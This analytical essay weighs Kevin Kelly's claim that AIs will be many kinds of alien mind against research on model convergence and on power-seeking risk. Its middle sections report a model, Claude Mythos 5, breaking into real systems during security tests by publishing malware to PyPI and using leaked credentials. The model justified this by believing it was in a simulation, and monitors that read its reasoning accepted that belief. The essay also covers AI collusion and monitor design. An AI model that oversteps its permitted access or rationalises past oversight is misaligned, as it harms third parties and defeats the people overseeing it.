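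In the summer of 2026, Kelly still thought AIs lacked world sense, and wrote that those given robot bodies "flail, flounder, and stall". But he credits world sense with making Waymo's self-driving cars better drivers than humans, so AIs don't all lack it to the same degree. His conclusion about jobs has held up less well. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review Claude's work, but a system that writes 90% of a company's code does a large part of a real job, even if it learns poorly from experience.

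Even if both gaps remain, they are weak evidence for a trade-off. Kelly says engineers are trying to add both missing abilities, and he doesn't argue that an LLM would have to lose its knowledge of chemistry to learn how balls bounce. He expects the next big jump in AI to come when somebody solves continuous learning.

### Whether AIs think like people

AIs could be unlike humans and still very like one another. Kelly's main argument that they will be unlike humans is about materials. A process that is quick on one kind of hardware may be impractically slow on another, so silicon minds will settle into the kinds of thinking that silicon does well. He adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system in the gut. A machine made of something close to brain tissue might think like us, but the closer it got, the less economic sense it would make to build one, since people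 can already make a human in nine months.

Given this argument, AIs will probably reach their answers differently from humans. But it is much weaker evidence about how strange the answers themselves will be, because different methods can produce the same answer, as when a calculator and a child both get 56 from seven times eight. The strangeness of a system's answers may depend more on what it learns from than on the hardware it runs on.

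Kelly himself argues for this in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, which traces the models' intelligence to the thinking contained in human writing. A grammar book is nearly enough to write one coherent sentence, but a paragraph takes logic, and a scientific paper has to connect a hypothesis to evidence. Huh and colleagues report that models that have learned only from text arrange colours in much the same way as human perception does.

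Kelly thinks LLMs still lack intuition, continuous learning and disruptive insight. People have all three, so this description makes an LLM sound like a very well-read person with some abilities missing. But Kelly's word "alien" suggests ways of thinking that people don't have at all.

Huh and colleagues suggest that the resemblance also arises because AI developers often try to imitate human reasoning. If so, Kelly could be right that a vast range of minds is possible, even though the industry spends most of its money on those most like ours.

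### Whether AIs think like each other

In *Latent Space as a New Medium* (July 2026), Kelly asked whether AIs will differ from one another. A latent space is an AI model's internal map of ideas, on which related things such as cats and dogs lie close together. He proposed thinking of each model's map as a species. If the maps differ, a new kind of taxonomist could classify them. If they converge, the shared map might reflect the structure of knowledge, or even of reality.

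Huh and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that the maps are converging. They showed the same pictures to 78 vision models, listed each picture's nearest neighbours on each model's map, and counted how many neighbours each pair of models shared. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar maps. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, they also found that better language models matched vision models more closely. They argue that fewer maps work for many tasks than for one, so general models have less room to differ. But the match between language and vision reached only 0.16, where the maximum is 1, and they warn that special-purpose systems might not converge at all.

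If they are right, Kelly's prediction of variety depends on his prediction of specialisation. Predicting how proteins fold has little in common with keeping a car in its motorway lane, so specialised AIs could be very different from each other. General models that learn from much the same text to do much the same jobs are far less likely to differ so much.

Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that bigger models can look more alike by chance. Bigger models have more dimensions, which inflates some measures of similarity, and more layers, which gives researchers more chances to find a good match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction,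 the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still tended to place the same things near each other, though not at the same distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction for layers can itself remove the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

Similar maps may not mean similar reasoning, either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models resemble each other mostly in how they process a question, not in how they work out an answer. Untrained networks with random settings were even more alike than trained ones, which suggests much of the resemblance comes from their shared design.

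Another approach is to compare what models write. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

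Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, however, because two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

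People might choose the river too, but neither team asked any people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did compare LLMs with people. On creative tasks, the LLMs' answers were much more alike than the people's.

Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Shared mistakes are better evidence that models are alike than shared right answers, because two models can agree on a right answer simply because it is right. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a harder test with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

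Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree on them more often than if they picked at random. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for this by estimating the difficulty of each question and answer choice. The excess agreement shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But their estimates of difficulty came from the same models' answers, so if every model shares a weakness, the method counts it as question difficulty. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the resemblance appeared only after they added models from other companies. They couldn't tell whether the models are independent or so similar that the method can't detect the similarity.

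Two more recent papers give mixed evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Lucky guesses will explain some of that gap, but some of it probably reflects differences in what the models know. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models wrote programs whose failures were less like those of other models' programs, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found in exam answers.

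Leading models differ more clearly in how often they guess when they can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In its results from October and November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%. That difference matters a lot to anyone choosing a model for medical or legal questions, but it is more like the difference between a rash person and a cautious one than between two species.

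## What the view implies for arguments about AI risk

Kelly built his case for many kinds of minds in answer to people who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. The argument behind that fear has four steps:

1. AIs will surpass humans in the abilities that confer power.
2. They will pursue goals.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Greater ability will let the AIs prevail.

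Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a detailed version of the argument that AI might seek power over people. He worries about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans using a model of the world, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner with a badly chosen goal might try to get power and keep it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. He put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

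Kelly disputes the claim that AIs will surpass humans. In his 2017 essay on The Technium, he objects to a graph in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that shows intelligence as a single rising line. Kelly says this treats intelligence like a sound that gets louder until it roars. He expects a Cambrian explosion of varieties instead of an intelligence explosion, with most of them "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

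Kelly's evidence was that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but the results weren't. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more effort, so AI rises one level at a time. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But Kurzweil was explaining why he still felt comfortable with his forecast for 2029, and AI that rises one level at a time can still reach the highest levels.

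Variety doesn't rule out improvement. The original Cambrian explosion produced many new kinds of animal, including some of the first large predators. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can copy itself many times and one that starts a chain of ever greater minds. His better argument against a sudden explosion is that inventing new minds takes experiments and data as well as thought. That would slow AI research, though probably less than it slows medicine, where researchers have to wait for cells to grow.

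Carlsmith's argument does not require an intelligence explosion. He puts less weight than some writers on very rapid progress, self-improving AI or a single actor coming to dominate the world. If AIs pass humans slowly, in one powerful skill after another, people will have more time to react, but the same conflict could still arise.

### The asteroid comparison

Kelly ends the 2017 essay by calling superhuman AI a remote but possible existential threat, with a probability "greater than zero". He agrees with people who worry about this threat that engineers should build friendly AIs and work out how to give them "self-replicating values that match ours". But he compares the risk to that of an asteroid strike. He thinks people should support the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from asteroids, but shouldn't let the risk of a strike govern climate policy, space travel or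 city planning.

Comparing superhuman AI to an asteroid strike is too reassuring. Astronomers can estimate the odds of a strike from craters and surveys of the sky, whereas Kelly's low odds for superhuman AI are only as firm as his arguments about scales and trade-offs. AI companies can also make AI more dangerous, while city planners can't make an asteroid more likely to hit. City planners probably would consider asteroids if astronomers put the chance of a civilisation-ending strike by 2070 at 10%.

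Kelly's optimism gives him another reason to take small risks seriously. In *Protopia*, a 2026 post on The Technium, he describes progress as an improvement of one or two percent a year that compounds over centuries. At one percent, the world would be about 20 times better after 300 years. He adds that a catastrophe such as a nuclear world war could halt this progress, so people need institutions to make sure one never happens. His examples are asteroid tracking, nuclear monitoring and climate relief. AI would seem to belong on that list, since he also expects it to create the greatest problems people have ever had.

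### Dangerous without being good at everything

Kelly predicts that no single AI will do everything better than people, but a takeover wouldn't require such a system. Carlsmith's short list of skills that bring power consists of scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. An AI could excel at these and still be bad at other things, such as basketball. Carlsmith also counts a group of smaller systems if together they can more or less fully automate the work, so a large group of Kelly's specialists could qualify.

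AIs already have some of the hacking skill. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left the models online. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get an email account, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it used a free email provider and uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

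Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

This falls far short of a takeover. Each run involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide. But the fact that LLMs lack world sense, continuous learning and other abilities Kelly lists is little reassurance if a model can break into a company without them.

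Kelly could reply that specialised minds may not pursue dangerous kinds of goals, and Carlsmith partly agrees. Translating a document doesn't seem to require planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does plan, but only about a Go board. If companies met most needs with tools like these, few AIs would have a model of the world that included power they could gain. This was a good reply in 2017, but it is weaker now that leading companies build general models that can pursue a task for a day. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

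Kelly could also point out that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. A human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so people owe much of their power to accumulated culture and technology. But AIs already have some access to both, since they learn from much of human culture during training and people are connecting them to technology.

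### Whether alien minds are more dangerous

Kelly sees alienness as the chief asset of AIs. Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the same vast space of possible minds but draws a warning from it. His 2008 post *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* shows all of humanity as a tiny dot on a map of that space. Two AI designs, he writes, might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He concludes that nobody should generalise about all minds. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

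The view that AIs could be many kinds of alien minds undermines both the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI would be kind and the idea that every AI would want to conquer us. Yudkowsky doesn't argue in his post that most minds would be hostile, and knowing which minds are possible doesn't tell us which ones people will build. The argument that alien minds would be dangerous relies on Carlsmith's point that power helps with most goals. If he is right, variety offers limited protection, because AIs with very different goals could still compete with people for the same computers and money.

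Yudkowsky also warns against predicting what a mind will do by imagining oneself in its place. Taking an AI's explanations at face value is similarly risky. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, which was the explanation Claude gave in its written reasoning. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis.

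But the failure itself isn't very alien, since people who badly want to finish something also find reasons to think it does no harm. An AI can be dangerous because it is strange, or because it has a familiar human weakness and can work for 34 hours without a break.

In Kelly's defence, engineers don't pick at random from all possible minds. LLMs learn from human writing, so they may absorb human values along with human thinking. Kelly has recently gone further, suggesting in *AIs Want to Be Honest* that LLMs have a bias towards truth, because true statements support one another and false ones fit badly with the rest of what the model has learned. *The Emergent Self Loop*, which he wrote after interviewing Claude for about ten hours, reports an idea from some AI researchers that a model can reinforce its own good behaviour until it becomes a lasting tendency.

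The argument about truth may explain how a model recognises a true statement, but it doesn't show that the model will tell people the truth, since a good liar also has to know the truth. When Kelly asked Claude in the interview whether it could be evil, it replied that it could, through rationalisation and the "harm that comes from being very capable and slightly wrong". Within months, Anthropic described something very similar in Mythos 5.

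Kelly can consistently hold that AIs will think in alien ways and have human values. But those values have to come from training, which could go wrong separately for each new kind of mind. If people build 1,000 kinds of AI, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, there is a 63% chance that at least one is unsafe.

### A billion AIs or four

One unsafe AI among a thousand would matter less if the others could contain it. Kelly puts a good deal of hope in having many AIs. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, he writes that he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four.

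He describes such a world in *Swarm Intelligence* (October 2026), set fifty years from now. By then, AI is always present and rarely noticed. It consists of thousands of species of mind that depend on one another like the creatures of a coral reef. Some are about as smart as an insect, and others are mathematical geniuses. No company or government controls the whole system, though some may control bottlenecks.

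Kelly considers sudden collapse a prime danger, because the swarm seizes up if its parts are too tightly connected and flies apart if they are too loosely connected. He also expects parasites, scams and hostile agents to flourish, so somebody will have to build the equivalent of an immune system. When the swarm causes harm, there may be no single owner or operator to blame, so people will need new kinds of insurance and law, and ways to trace which AIs influenced which. He thinks managing the swarm will be more like gardening than engineering, with people planting many species, fencing them in and cultivating the ones that behave well.

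Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, use history to support a similar view. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the system did for the whole economy, so in that sense the system was smarter than him. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AIs. They think policies designed to stop a single runaway mind may target a technology that will never exist.

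One proposal is to put as much effort into institutions for AIs as into the AIs themselves. A courtroom works because the judge, attorney and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Governments could similarly give some AIs the role of checking others. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination.

Using one AI to audit another requires the two to differ, just as a court requires the judge and the defendant to be different people. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so an AI auditor might overlook what the audited AI gets wrong. If each of three monitors misses one attack in ten and their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single monitor.

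Anthropic's tests of several monitors on its incidents give some support to Kelly's preference for variety. Monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed its attack because they accepted its conclusion that the environment was a simulation, but filters designed to detect hacking would have blocked it. This supports variety only if the AIs that do the checking really are different, which a billion copies of one model would not be.

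A variety of AIs can also produce the general AI that Kelly doubted. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, imagine four AI agents preparing a financial report. One finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and writes up the results. None of them could produce the report alone. A network with enough complementary specialists might do any task that people routinely do. The paper calls such a network a "patchwork AGI". Every AI in it could be as specialised as Kelly expected. A patchwork AGI might also arrive unnoticed, because no single system would have the full range of abilities.

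The agents might also work together against people. Economists have shown that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, by observing the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AIs could settle on harmful strategies in the same way. Many of the agents might be copies of one model, which would make coordination easier.

They still think that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe dealings between agents more easily than thoughts inside one mind. Many of their proposals come from finance. Agents would trade in a market separated from the open internet, and each would have an ID tied to a legal owner. Agents would put down a deposit before risky jobs and lose it if they misbehaved. Automatic circuit breakers would halt trading when trouble began to spread.

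Most of this requires somebody to run the market, and Kelly expects nobody will be able to control the swarm. Tomašev and colleagues also see a danger in central control, since people or AIs who captured it could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. But Kelly's approach also needs somebody to maintain it. He recommends fences and containment, and the Anthropic incidents happened because somebody left a gap in the containment.

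Spreading AI would also spread its dangers. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, Kelly estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability halves every six or seven months. Elsewhere he puts the cost of training a new model at half a billion dollars. If the trend continued for ten years, training an equally capable model would cost between about $500 and $3,500. He welcomes the prospect of people owning AIs without having to follow anyone else's guidelines, but some of those people would build AIs that hack. Defenders would have much better AIs by then, so this wouldn't necessarily end in disaster, but it isn't obviously safer than four companies that a government can inspect.

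Kelly's swarm of AIs makes a takeover by one AI less likely, but it does less to prevent a gradual loss of control. In the future he describes, people depend on AI for nearly everything, have mostly stopped noticing it, and have no institution that can control it. Even without a takeover, it is hard to see how they would change course if they wanted to.

### Values, rules and a missing theory

Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. Kelly thinks rules alone can't achieve it, because everyday life has too many exceptions. In *The Emergent Self Loop*, he considers whether Claude should explain how to pick a lock. Some people ask for good reasons and others for bad ones, and no rule will always tell them apart. He therefore favours Anthropic's approach of giving Claude core values to guide its decisions.

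Kelly's own draft for robots, *A Catechism for Robots*, combines a few simple rules, such as telling the truth and not stealing, with two core values, honesty and humility. Humility includes being suspicious of reasoning that leads to convenient conclusions, which is advice Mythos 5 needed.

The draft is riskier on obedience because, under it, robots should heed people only to the extent that those people are doing good, and should challenge anyone who intends harm, including harm to the robot. If someone orders a robot to do harm, the robot has to judge how far to interfere. A robot with excellent judgement might do well under these instructions, but one that is good at finding excuses could do a lot of damage. Kelly also hopes that robots will eventually create autonomous beings of their own and pass on their moral training, but they could pass on any mistakes in that training too.

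In *Without a theory of intelligence*, on The Technium, Kelly says there is a good chance that "real alignment" will require a theory of intelligence. Engineers may need to know what thinking should look like inside an AI before they can build core values into it. He writes that they currently rely on unscientific trial and error.

Anthropic's investigation largely supports his view. The company found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though more alignment training seems to reduce it. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, so trial and error evidently helps. But if reliable alignment requires a theory that nobody has, companies are building new minds without knowing how to make them safe, and the danger is much less remote than an asteroid strike.
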